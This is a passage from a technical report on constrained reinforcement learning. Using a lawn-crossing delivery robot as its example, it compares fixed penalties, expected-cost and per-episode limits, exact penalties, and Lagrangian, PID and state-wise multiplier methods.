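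At the matching penalty of 6.67, the lower end of the window, crossing and the path both score 8.33. As on the dry path, the tie does not make the right mixture the best choice, because crossing every time, at five times the permitted rate, scores just as well. The owner's limit also no longer affects the matching penalty, which is 6.67 for every d between 0.1 and 1.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

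In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári gives an example with two states. An episode starts in the left state with probability β and otherwise in the right one, and only the first step counts. The agent earns a main reward and a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. In the right state it has no choice and earns 1 of each. In the left state it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 of the main reward but −1 of the second.

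If β = 0.8, an agent that always moves has an average second reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which breaks the limit. An agent that always stays is within the limit but averages only 0.2 of the main reward. The best policy moves with probability 0.25, which brings the average second reward to zero and the average main reward to 0.4. This probability rises to two thirds at β = 0.6 and to 1 at β = 0.5, so the best way to act in the left state depends on how often the agent starts somewhere else. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a policy that is best from every starting state.

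Even a designer who knows the right multiplier cannot always solve a constrained problem by adding the two rewards together and solving an ordinary MDP. Szepesvári calls the belief that this works the scalarization fallacy. With a multiplier λ, moving right from the left state is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the right multiplier is 1 and every policy ties. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never randomises, so if all such policies fall short in the constrained problem, no single reward can make only the right policies best.

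He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. But an opponent who notices that strategy can exploit it, and only an equal mixture of the three moves can't be exploited.

In the constrained problem, the opponent is whoever sets the penalty. The robot chooses a policy π to make

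J(π) − P(J_C(π) − d)

as large as possible, and the opponent chooses P to make it as small as possible. If the robot crosses more than once in nine deliveries, the opponent gains by raising P. If it crosses less often, the opponent gains by lowering P.

Suppose the robot must choose its policy first. The opponent can then raise the penalty without bound for any policy over the limit, so the robot picks the best feasible policy, and the result is 9.67. If the opponent must choose the penalty first, the result is 11 for P = 5, 10 for P = 10, and 9.67 for P = 6.67, which is the lowest the opponent can get. Mathematicians call it strong duality when these two results are equal. The right penalty therefore gives the best feasible return, but it doesn't identify the policy that earns it.

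The equality holds because the problem is linear when policies can randomise. Each policy takes each action in each state with some frequency, counted with later steps discounted. The task return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, up to a constant factor, and the expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. The possible frequencies satisfy a set of linear equations, so finding the best feasible policy is a linear programme, for which strong duality is a standard theorem. With n constraints, some best policy randomises in at most n states, so the robot needs to randomise only at the edge of the lawn.

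### When the policy may not use chance

Choosing actions at random may still be unacceptable. An owner who asks why the robot crossed her lawn on Tuesday will not like hearing that the choice was random. Szepesvári has the same worry about websites and self-driving cars, where randomness makes decisions hard to explain and accountability unclear.

Requiring a deterministic policy makes the constrained problem much harder. Suppose a map has N junctions joined by one-way streets, and an agent starts at one junction and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves that junction. With discount factor γ, its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ^N) if it returns every N steps, and a designer can require this total by setting it as both an upper and a lower limit. A deterministic policy always takes the same street out of a given junction, so it meets both limits only if it makes a round trip through every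 junction once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly on every large map.

Fixed penalties also fail more badly when the policy must always do the same thing. Let q = d = 0.7. The path is then the best feasible policy of this kind, with a return of 9. But no penalty selects it, because mixing crossing and refusing earns more at the same expected cost. With q = 0.1 the right policy at least tied for best, whereas here the path never does. At P = 15, for example, crossing and refusing both score 0, while the path scores −1.5.

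Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use this kind of failure as their first argument against fixed penalties in deep learning. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the point where sin x = ε. For ε = 0.6, the minimum value of cos x is 0.8.

A fixed penalty instead minimises cos x + c·sin x. The graph of this sum is an arch between x = 0 and x = π/2, so its minimum is always at one of those ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where cos x has its worst value, 1. At c = 1 the sum is 1 at both ends, lower than the 1.4 it takes at the correct answer. In general, fixed weights miss any solution on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve, and a designer can't tell whether the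 solution lies there without solving the constrained problem.

This argument has less force in reinforcement learning, because an agent that can randomise between actions fills in the dents in the set of achievable outcomes. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise keeps the average of sin x at 0.6 and lowers the average of cos x to 0.4, which is better than the deterministic solution. The argument applies in full when the policy must be deterministic, and perhaps also when a neural network cannot represent the required mixture.

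Their second argument is that coefficients take a lot of work to tune. The third is about accountability, and it would hold even if tuning took no work. A threshold is a statement about the trained system that is either true or false, so other people can check it and object to it. Changing d from 0 to 0.05 visibly relaxes the rule, while lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning. On the dry path, lowering P from 7 to 5 takes the robot from never crossing to always crossing, and the lawn's owner could not tell that from the two numbers.

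This is a good reason to publish a threshold, but it doesn't settle how to train. A designer could announce that the robot will cross on at most 5 per cent of deliveries, train it with a penalty, and test it against the announced figure. That designer would be as accountable as one who trained with a constraint. The difference is that the constrained formulation requires the designer to write the figure down before training starts.

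Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit the problem better when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold, as with the soft rules in this report. They also accept that fixed penalties are simple and often good enough. Constrained training can be difficult because it relies on noisy cost estimates and may oscillate, and the remedies add settings of their own. A system that meets a constraint in training may also break it on new data, as the insulin agents did with new patients. They reply that penalties generalise no better, and that a system can reach a good trade-off without meeting the requirement.

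### What a single reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that using a more complicated reward than the task reward minus a multiple of the cost doesn't help, as long as the reward depends only on the current state and action. The paper treats a task as a ranking of all policies. If any such reward reproduces a ranking based on several reward signals, a weighted sum of those signals does too. The ranking for a constrained problem puts policies that meet the limit above those that don't, and orders the policies that meet it by task return alone. A weighted sum can reproduce this ranking only in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

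The robot example shows why, again with q = 0.1 and d = 0.2. Crossing on a fifth of jobs and refusing the rest returns 3, with an expected cost of 0.2. Taking the path on a third of jobs and refusing the rest also returns 3, with an expected cost of 0.033. Both policies are feasible, so the constrained problem ranks them equally. A weighted sum ranks them equally only if the penalty is zero, and then crossing every time ranks highest.

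Skalse and Abate write that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly as well as put the right one first. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it the best one, but writing that reward may require already knowing the policy, which defeats the purpose of training.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) likewise finds that a fixed reward function cannot express constrained problems. The paper recasts them as a game in which a second player keeps changing the reward.

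Some rules cannot be expressed as either penalties or constraints. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer with a complete map could list the positions from which the robot cannot get back and set c to 1 there, but the list would be wrong on a different map. No single reward captures the rule in every environment, and neither does any single cost function that depends only on the state and action.

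These results challenge Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which claims that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show that the hypothesis holds if and only if preferences satisfy five axioms, and they argue that constrained problems violate two of them.

The first is independence, which requires that an agent who prefers one option to another still does so when both come with the same chance of some third outcome. Suppose the limit d is 0.5 and q = 0.1. Only the path is feasible, so the robot should take it. Now suppose customers cancel half of all jobs before the robot sets off. Crossing on every remaining job has an expected cost of 0.5, which is within the limit, and returns 7.5 on average, compared with 4.5 for the path. The robot should now cross, even though the jobs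 that go ahead are unchanged.

The second is continuity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C should be exactly as good as B. (Bowling and colleagues' example of this does not fit their own table of rewards, but the claim is correct.) With a dry path and d = 0, the robot prefers the path to refusing and refusing to crossing. Any gamble between the path and crossing is worse than refusing if it has even a tiny chance of crossing, and better if it has none, so no gamble is exactly as good as refusing.

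Szepesvári and Bowling and colleagues agree on the mathematics, but Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow, while Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. A hard rule is not defective for breaking continuity, because it is meant to rule out such a trade. Breaking independence is a more serious problem, since few lawn owners would agree that the robot may cross their lawns because other people cancelled.

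### A budget of violations

The best policy usually uses all of the cost that an expected-cost limit allows. Suppose the owner chose d = 0.2 to leave a margin for wet weather. If the robot's steering improves until it slides on only 2 per cent of trips along the path, the best policy raises deliberate crossings from 11 to 18 per cent of deliveries, so the lawn is no better protected.

The robot also uses its permitted violations where they gain the most reward. At the two houses from before, with dry paths, crossing gains 6 at the first and 30 at the second. If each house receives half of the deliveries and d = 0.05 across all deliveries, the best policy crosses on 10 per cent of trips to the second house and never at the first. The second owner suffers all the damage, although the robot crosses on only 5 per cent of deliveries overall.

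A designer can fix both problems by adding constraints. A separate limit for each house stops the robot from sacrificing one lawn. If the sensors can tell a slide from a deliberate crossing, the designer can set a threshold of 0 for deliberate crossings and 0.2 for slides, and the best policy is then to take the path every time. This is closer to what people usually mean by a norm, which forbids the deliberate act and requires reasonable care against accidents, a distinction that a single average of all violations cannot express.

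### Limits on each episode

An average can also hide very uneven behaviour. Suppose an episode is now a day of ten deliveries on a dry path, and the owner tolerates two crossings a day. The following policies spread their crossings differently:

| Policy | Average crossings per day | Days over the limit | Average excess over the limit | Average on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossings every day | 2 | 0% | 0 | 2 |
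| Ten crossings on one day in five, otherwise none | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 10 |
| Ten crossings on one day in twenty, otherwise two | 2.4 | 5% | 0.4 | 10 |

An average limit of 2 accepts the first two policies and rejects the third, even though the third exceeds the daily limit far less often than the second. A chance constraint limits the share of days over the limit, so it accepts the third policy if that share can be as high as 5 per cent. But once the robot has made a third crossing in a day, seven more make no difference to the constraint, so it gives the robot no reason to stop.

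Limiting the average excess, or the average on the worst days, removes this effect. The average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes is usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for a limit on the average excess, which is a different quantity.

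The strictest version requires every day to stay within the limit, with probability one. Jiang and colleagues suggest it for an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. Limiting the average would not work there, because charge left over from one trip cannot make up for a shortage on another. Even in this version, a limit above zero allows some crossings, and the robot will make its two every day.

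If the path is slippery, a robot with this kind of limit has to count how many times it has been on the grass. After the second time, it must refuse every remaining job that day, because it might slide again. This count has to be part of the state, like the "muddy" variable.

Once the state includes the cost so far, a penalty can apply only from the third crossing of the day onwards. Any such penalty above 6 produces exactly two crossings a day, which an ordinary penalty on every crossing cannot reliably do.

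Jiang and colleagues work out which penalties correspond to which limits. Each penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the limit. A penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess. A fixed penalty, regardless of the size of the excess, corresponds to a chance constraint, and an infinite penalty corresponds to a limit that holds with probability one.

For the two finite charges, however, the theorems state only that the best policy under a given penalty is also the best policy for some level of the constraint. They do not establish that a designer can pick the level. Suppose the owner allows the robot to exceed the limit on 5 per cent of days. Making ten crossings instead of two gains the robot 48. If the charge for exceeding the limit is below 48, the robot exceeds it every day, and if the charge is above 48, it never does. At exactly 48, the two options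 tie again. A chance constraint has the same problem as an average over deliveries because it is an average over days. Only a limit that must hold with probability one can be fully converted into a rule about states.

Jiang and colleagues also look for a penalty that guarantees the agent meets the ordinary limit on average cost. Their penalty is λ times the whole cost of any episode that goes over the limit. They show that λ is large enough if it equals the gain from ignoring the limit divided by the gap between the limit and the highest average cost that episodes within the limit can contribute. For the robot this gap is zero, because it can make exactly two crossings every day, so the formula gives no finite answer. If the owner had set the limit at 2.5 instead of 2, which permits the same number of crossings on any day, the formula would give 48/0.5 = 96, although any λ above 4.8 would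 be enough.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), by the same four researchers, compares this method with an ordinary penalty on all costs. In its example, an agent chooses among three routes. Two each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The average cost may be at most 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary penalty has to exceed 2.5 per unit of cost for the agent to prefer the third route. If the penalty applies only to the two routes that exceed the limit, anything above 1 per unit is enough.

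The smaller penalty helps during learning, but both methods lead to the same policy, which takes the third route 80 per cent of the time and earns 4 on average. A policy that took the high-cost routes half the time would have an average cost of exactly 4 and earn 5.5. Both penalties therefore keep the agent within the limit, but the agent earns a lower return than the limit allows.

Adding the running total to the state also helps make an agent cautious about risk. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Bowling and colleagues reply that a larger state can fix such cases. As with the automata, this makes the learning problem larger.

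### Penalties on the excess

A designer can apply the same idea to the expected cost itself, by penalising only the part above the threshold. The agent then maximises

J(π) − ρ·max(0, J_C(π) − d),

where ρ is the new penalty coefficient. With q = 0.1 and d = 0.2, a robot that crosses on a share x of its deliveries has a task return of 9 + 6x and an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.9x. Up to x = 1/9 it pays nothing, so more crossings are better. Beyond that, each increase in x gains 6 and loses 0.9ρ per unit. For every ρ above 6.67, the best choice is exactly one crossing in nine, which an ordinary penalty could not single out.

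This penalty also works without chance. With q = 0.7 and d = 0.7, the path scores 9, refusing scores 0 and crossing scores 15 − 0.3ρ, so the path is best for every ρ above 20. Feasible policies incur no penalty, so raising ρ does not change how they compare, and ρ has no upper limit. Mathematicians call a penalty exact if some finite coefficient gives the same solutions as the constraint. This penalty is exact if there is a ceiling on how much return an agent can gain per unit of expected cost above the threshold, and any ρ above that ceiling is enough. A ceiling always exists in an MDP with finitely many states and actions if the agent may use any randomised policy and at least one policy is feasible. A ceiling may not exist for a neural network, because the return could rise ever more steeply as the policy approaches the threshold.

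Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism and count them as constrained methods. The exemption is fair, because such a penalty keeps d in the problem. However, the penalty is no longer a reward in the usual sense, because whether a particular crossing is penalized depends on how often the robot crosses on other days. The training program therefore has to estimate the expected cost of the whole policy before it can calculate the penalty.

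The penalty's slope also jumps from zero to ρ at the threshold, which can make training unstable. Squaring the excess removes the jump but makes the penalty inexact, because very small violations are then barely penalized. In the robot's case with q = 0.1, the best policy under a squared penalty exceeds the limit by 3.33/ρ. With ρ = 100, the expected cost is 0.233 instead of 0.2, and no finite coefficient brings it down to 0.2.

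*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) combines a squared penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier holds the policy's expected cost at the limit, and the squared term helps to push the cost back down when it goes over. Because the squared term and its slope are both zero for every feasible policy, adding it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem. *CSPO* also adjusts the correction for how sensitive the expected cost is to changes in the policy, so that the same violation leads to a stronger correction where the cost is less sensitive.

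When d = 0, the whole expected cost is excess over the threshold, so an ordinary fixed penalty already penalizes the excess. This is why Massiani and colleagues could prove that a finite penalty is enough when the agent can avoid every violation. On the slippery path, refusal is the only feasible policy when d = 0, and the ceiling is the upper end of the window, which is 90 at q = 0.1.

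## Adjusting the penalty during training

A designer who has chosen a threshold d but doesn't know which penalty will meet it can let the training program search for one. The standard way is the Lagrangian method, which repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on the reward r(s,a) − λc(s,a) with the current value of λ.
2. Run the policy and measure its expected cost J_C.
3. Change λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

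Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier and η is its step size. λ rises if the policy breaks the rule more often than the limit d, and falls if the policy breaks it less often. The maximum keeps λ from falling below zero, because a negative λ would reward the agent for violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price.

Suppose the robot with the slippery path (q = 0.1) has a limit of d = 0.2, with η = 1 and λ starting at 0. In each round, the robot finds the best policy for the current λ, and the program measures that policy's expected cost exactly. While λ is below 6.67, the best policy is to cross every time, and each round raises λ by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Above 6.67, the best policy is to take the path, and each round lowers λ by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

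| Rounds | Policy | Expected cost | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | cross | 1 | 7.2 |
| 10–15 | path | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 16 | cross | 1 | 7.4 |
| 17–24 | path | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 25 | cross | 1 | 7.4 |

From round 16 onwards, the robot repeats a cycle of one round of crossing and eight rounds on the path. Over each cycle the average cost is 0.2 and the average return is 9.67, the same as for the best feasible policy, which crosses on one delivery in nine. But the robot doesn't use that policy in any round. If training stops after a path round, the owner gets a robot that never crosses on purpose and earns a return of 9, and if it stops after the crossing round, the robot crosses every time. With a smaller step size of η = 0.01, λ stays within 0.01 of 6.67, but the robot still switches between the same two policies.

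### Oscillation and violations during training

Real training changes the policy gradually, so the policy lags behind λ and the swings are larger. If the robot used the best policy for the value λ had five rounds earlier, it would cross for 6 rounds and then take the path for 48, and λ would swing between 6.1 and 10.9.

Gradual learning can also make the policy oscillate. Suppose the robot deliberately crosses on a share x of its deliveries, and training adjusts x a little at a time. Its penalised return is 9 + 6x − λ(0.1 + 0.9x), so x rises while λ is below 6.67 and falls while λ is above it. Meanwhile, λ rises while x is above 1/9 and falls while x is below it. When λ reaches 6.67, x stops rising but is still above 1/9, so λ keeps rising and x starts to fall. When x gets back to 1/9, λ is at its peak, so x keeps falling. With very small steps, x and λ circle the solution for ever.

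Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, where λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They point out that the standard update is what engineers call integral control, because λ depends only on the accumulated excess of the cost over the limit.

That accumulated excess also determines how many violations occur before the method works. As long as λ doesn't hit zero, its total change is η times the sum of J_C − d over all rounds. To raise λ from 0 to 6.67, the sum must reach 6.67/η. If each round has 100 deliveries, that is about 667 violations more than the limit permits with η = 1, and about 6,670 with η = 0.1. The same sum explains why the long-run average is still right. After 1,000 rounds with η = 1, λ is at most 7.4, so the average cost can't be more than 0.0074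 above the limit.

A large step size shortens the early phase but can lower the average return. With η = 120, the first round of crossing raises λ to 96, above the upper end of the robot's window (90), so the robot refuses every job in the next round. It then settles into a cycle of one round of crossing, one of refusing and six on the path. The average cost is still 0.2, but the average return falls from 9.67 to 8.63.

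This method has an advantage over a fixed penalty because λ can come down again. The beginner robot in the earlier example slides on half of its trips and refuses every job at a penalty of 40. If λ starts at 40 with η = 1, each round of refusal lowers it by 0.2. After about 110 rounds λ falls below 18, and the robot then takes the path in two rounds out of five, which keeps its average cost at 0.2.

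### Learning the multiplier slowly

Tessler and colleagues deal with the lag by changing λ much more slowly than the policy. Their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), updates λ slowest, the policy faster and the critic fastest. The critic is a network that estimates the penalised return from each state. In the theory, the step sizes for λ and the policy both shrink during training, but λ's shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the policy's approaches zero. This gives the policy time to settle before λ changes much.

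RCPO also handles limits that a critic cannot easily learn, such as a limit on average torque. It trains the critic and the policy on a discounted total of the cost, but updates λ from measurements of the quantity that the designer limited.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy, assuming that training to reduce the discounted cost alone never gets stuck at a policy above the limit. The proof also assumes that the policy converges to a single solution for each λ. The robot's best policy changes abruptly at λ = 6.67, so its policy can keep switching however small the steps in λ become.

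The main RCPO experiment limited the average torque of six simulated robots to 25 per cent, to protect the motors. The baselines used fixed penalty coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. For each robot, the table compares RCPO with the fixed coefficient that produced the most reward while keeping torque within the limit.

| Robot | Best fixed coefficient | Its torque | Its reward | RCPO's torque | RCPO's reward |
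|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4% | 12 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7% | 866 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | none | – | – | 24.3% | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

RCPO ended slightly above the limit on three of the six robots. The walker met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with RCPO, so RCPO made the result worse there. RCPO's large advantage on the half-cheetah is partly due to a coarse search of fixed coefficients. The coefficients 0.00001 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 10,000, and a value between them might have done as well as RCPO.

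ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduced the half-cheetah experiment and obtained results with RCPO comparable to the original's, but its results with fixed coefficients differed. In the original, a coefficient of 0.1 was enough to stop the robot from walking, whereas in the reproduction the robot still earned a reward of about 1,500 at a coefficient of 1, with an average torque of 39 per cent. For λ to grow fast enough in the reproduction, it needed a larger step size than the policy, contrary to the theory.

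### Responding to the current cost

A slow multiplier allows many violations before the penalty takes effect. Stooke and colleagues instead make λ respond immediately, using the PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the standard method, with K_I as η.

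The proportional term damps the oscillation. As the robot reduces its crossings, Δ shrinks, which lowers λ before x has fallen too far. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. In a task with a twelve-jointed, four-legged robot, the cost under the standard method swung up and down throughout training at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200 per episode. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the swings while the return stayed high. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training for every K_I below 0.1. Setting K_I to 0.1 without the proportional term also removed the swings in cost, but λ jumped between extremes and the robot's long-run return dropped,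 as the delivery robot's does with η = 120.

The proportional term vanishes once the cost settles at the limit, so the running total, I, must eventually supply all of λ. If I starts at zero, the delivery robot must still exceed the limit by a total of 6.67/K_I before I is large enough to do this. PID control prevents the extra violations caused by overshooting, but not the violations needed to build up I.

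An outside test in *Saute RL* (2022) was less favourable to PID control. It found no significant difference in performance between PID control and a standard Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In a task with a simulated car, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with the standard method and 19.9 with no constraint. But in the worst 1 per cent of episodes, the cost reached at least 83 with PID control, compared with 64 for the standard method.

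*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the penalty with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The standard and PID updates are special cases of this method. The paper's tests were all in simulation.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the extreme case in which the program chooses the best λ for the current policy without a step size. Because λ enters the penalised objective linearly, the best λ is always at one end of the permitted range. λ would jump to its maximum after a round of crossing and drop to zero after a round on the path. Their method changes the objective for λ so that the best λ can lie in between. It kept the average cost within the limit in all six test settings.

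### Getting a policy that the designer can use

Even when the average over training meets the limit, the designer still needs a policy to install in the robot. The usual theoretical guarantees cover a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the designer would have to store every policy and pick one at random, and that the constraint holds only on average over this pick. If a factory made one random pick for each robot it sold, about one robot in nine would cross the lawn on every delivery.

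Their remedy uses entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The program adds τ times the policy's entropy to its return, where τ is a small positive number, so that the best policy changes smoothly with λ. If the delivery robot's choice of route is a single decision and τ = 1, it crosses on 23 per cent of deliveries at λ = 8, on 11 per cent at λ = 8.98 and on 5 per cent at λ = 10. So λ can settle at 8.98, and the final policy crosses on one delivery in nine. In a longer task, the entropy bonus would also encourage randomness where it doesn't help, which is a reason to keep τ small. But at τ = 0.1 the policy changes ten times as steeply with λ, which brings it closer to the abrupt switch that the bonus was meant to prevent.

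For policies small enough to store in a table, Lu and colleagues prove that the number of training updates their method needs grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error of the final policy, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Most earlier guarantees for final policies assume that an episode can start in any state. Without this assumption, the best earlier rate they list is 1/ε^10, under which halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates. In a very small test, with one state and two actions, a standard method kept oscillating while theirs reached the best feasible policy. Training could still be slow under the 1/ε^3.5 guarantee.

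*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes use of the switching. The method adds λ to the agent's state, so the agent learns during training what to do for every value of λ. After training, the agent keeps updating λ as it works. The delivery robot would cross when λ fell below 6.67 and then take the path until λ had come down again. λ tracks how far the robot is over or under its allowance. An owner who objected to random crossings could at least be told that the robot crossed on a given day because it had some of its allowance left.

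They prove that the agent's long-run average costs stay within every limit with probability one, if some policy meets the limits with room to spare and the measured costs are correct on average. The long-run return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

In one of their examples, an agent must spend at least one-third of its time at each of two places and as much of the rest as possible at another place. They ran a standard method, which adjusts the policy and the multipliers together, for 400,000 short episodes. One multiplier passed its critical value after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do. An agent with the multipliers in its state has already learned what to do, so it switches at once.

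In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But the agent had no other task, and the requirements took up only half of its time, so the test shows little about how well the method maintains task return.

### A multiplier for each state

A single λ applies the same penalty everywhere, although different ranges of penalties worked at the robot's two houses. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) train a neural network that gives a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, so the penalty can differ from place to place. Each state then has its own constraint, which is stricter than a limit on the average.

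They also reverse the roles of task and cost. The agent minimises a cost, such as energy use, while keeping the reward above a set level. The agent fails at the task at the start of training, so λ can grow very large and destabilise learning. To prevent this, they multiply the reward term by λ/(1 + λ) and the cost term by 1/(1 + λ). This stops either weight from exceeding 1 and, for a given λ, doesn't change the best policy.

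In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stand up using as little force as possible while earning an average reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. It scored 0.96 with an average control penalty of 5.6. The same learning algorithm scored 0.95 with the task's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control, but its control penalty was 27.5.

Another test used a simulation of Minitaur, a four-legged robot, on rough ground, with a target speed of at least 0.5 metres per second. The robot trained with the constraint used an average of 143 watts and exceeded the target by 0.05 metres per second. The figure in watts includes a penalty for legs that hit the body. The baselines were trained with a penalty for power with a fixed coefficient, and received no extra reward for exceeding the target speed. With the largest of four coefficients, the robot stood still. With the next largest, it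 used 251 watts and exceeded the target by 0.13 metres per second.

The researchers also tried a single multiplier in place of λ(s) in this task. The robot alternated between walking too fast and too slowly for much of training, although it eventually converged. With λ(s), it tracked the target speed more closely. On a real robot arm, the method learned to reach for a target while required to keep a cube visible to a camera 95 per cent of the time. Training gave nearly all the weight to visibility at first, then moved about 80 per cent of it to reaching once the arm had met the requirement.

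*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that networks of this kind can make oscillation worse. A network gives similar multipliers to similar states, so raising λ at the edge of the lawn may also raise it on the safe strip of path beside it. The robot would then avoid the strip even though it has broken no rule there. The paper proposes adding a squared penalty on the excess, which responds immediately while the network is still adjusting. These findings don't contradict those of Bohez and colleagues, who constrained the robot's speed, but hazards with sharp boundaries may be harder for a network that smooths across neighbouring states.

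### Several rules at once

When there are several rules, the program updates a separate multiplier for each. If the agent takes a long time to learn one of the rules, its multiplier can grow until it outweighs everything else. Roy and colleagues normalise the weights on the task and the rules so that all are positive and add up to 1. For the delivery robot, λ = 6.67 corresponds to a weight of 0.87 on the lawn rule and 0.13 on the task.

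In one test of normalising the penalty multiplier, an agent was given the impossible rule of never touching the ground, which was replaced with a feasible rule after 7.5 million steps. The agent's learning stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed.

But normalisation leaves the task reward little weight while the agent is still breaking several rules. In the arena with the lava and the marker, an agent with five rules learned to follow them all but stopped trying to reach its goal. Roy and colleagues address this by adding a success constraint, which requires the agent to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Falling short of that rate raises the constraint's multiplier, just as breaking a rule raises that rule's multiplier. In another version, the task reward takes the success constraint's weight whenever that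 is larger than its own, so the agent can also learn from the small rewards for progress towards the goal.

Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. With the success constraint, the agent met all five limits and reached its goal. The further version learned the task much faster. The researchers' earlier search over fixed penalties had failed with only three rules, after about a billion training steps in total. The method also worked with four rules on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, where training took 50 million steps.

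However, a success constraint can make the problem impossible to solve. If the delivery robot slides on 30 per cent of its trips and d = 0.2, it can stay within the limit only by refusing at least a third of its jobs. A requirement to complete 99 per cent of its jobs then conflicts with the lawn rule. Neither constraint takes priority, so training ends in a compromise that the designer did not choose.

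### What the designer still has to set

The designer still has to choose the threshold d when λ is adjusted automatically. If no policy can meet d, λ grows until it reaches the maximum the designer has set.

The starting value of λ mainly affects violations early in training. With η = 1, the delivery robot crosses for nine rounds if λ starts at 0, but if λ starts at 10, it takes the path for 34 rounds before its first deliberate crossing. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 for their Mars rover and at 0 for the walking robots. Bohez and colleagues started with almost all the weight on the constraint, because their agents had to learn the task before they could save energy.

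The right step size depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies all of the robot's rewards by 10, the matching λ rises from 6.67 to 66.7, and the step size η must also be 10 times as large to give the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues avoid this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. In one task, they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 and by 10, which changed learning greatly unless they used this correction, when it stayed almost the same.

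The step size, K_I, seems to need more careful tuning when there are more rules. In one of Stooke and colleagues' tasks with a single limit, the proportional term kept the cost steady and the return high for K_I between about 0.0001 and 0.1. *LOCU* (2026) ran a similar test on a task with several constraints and found that PID control followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range around K_I = 0.001.

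## Constrained policy optimisation and how it compares with fixed penalties

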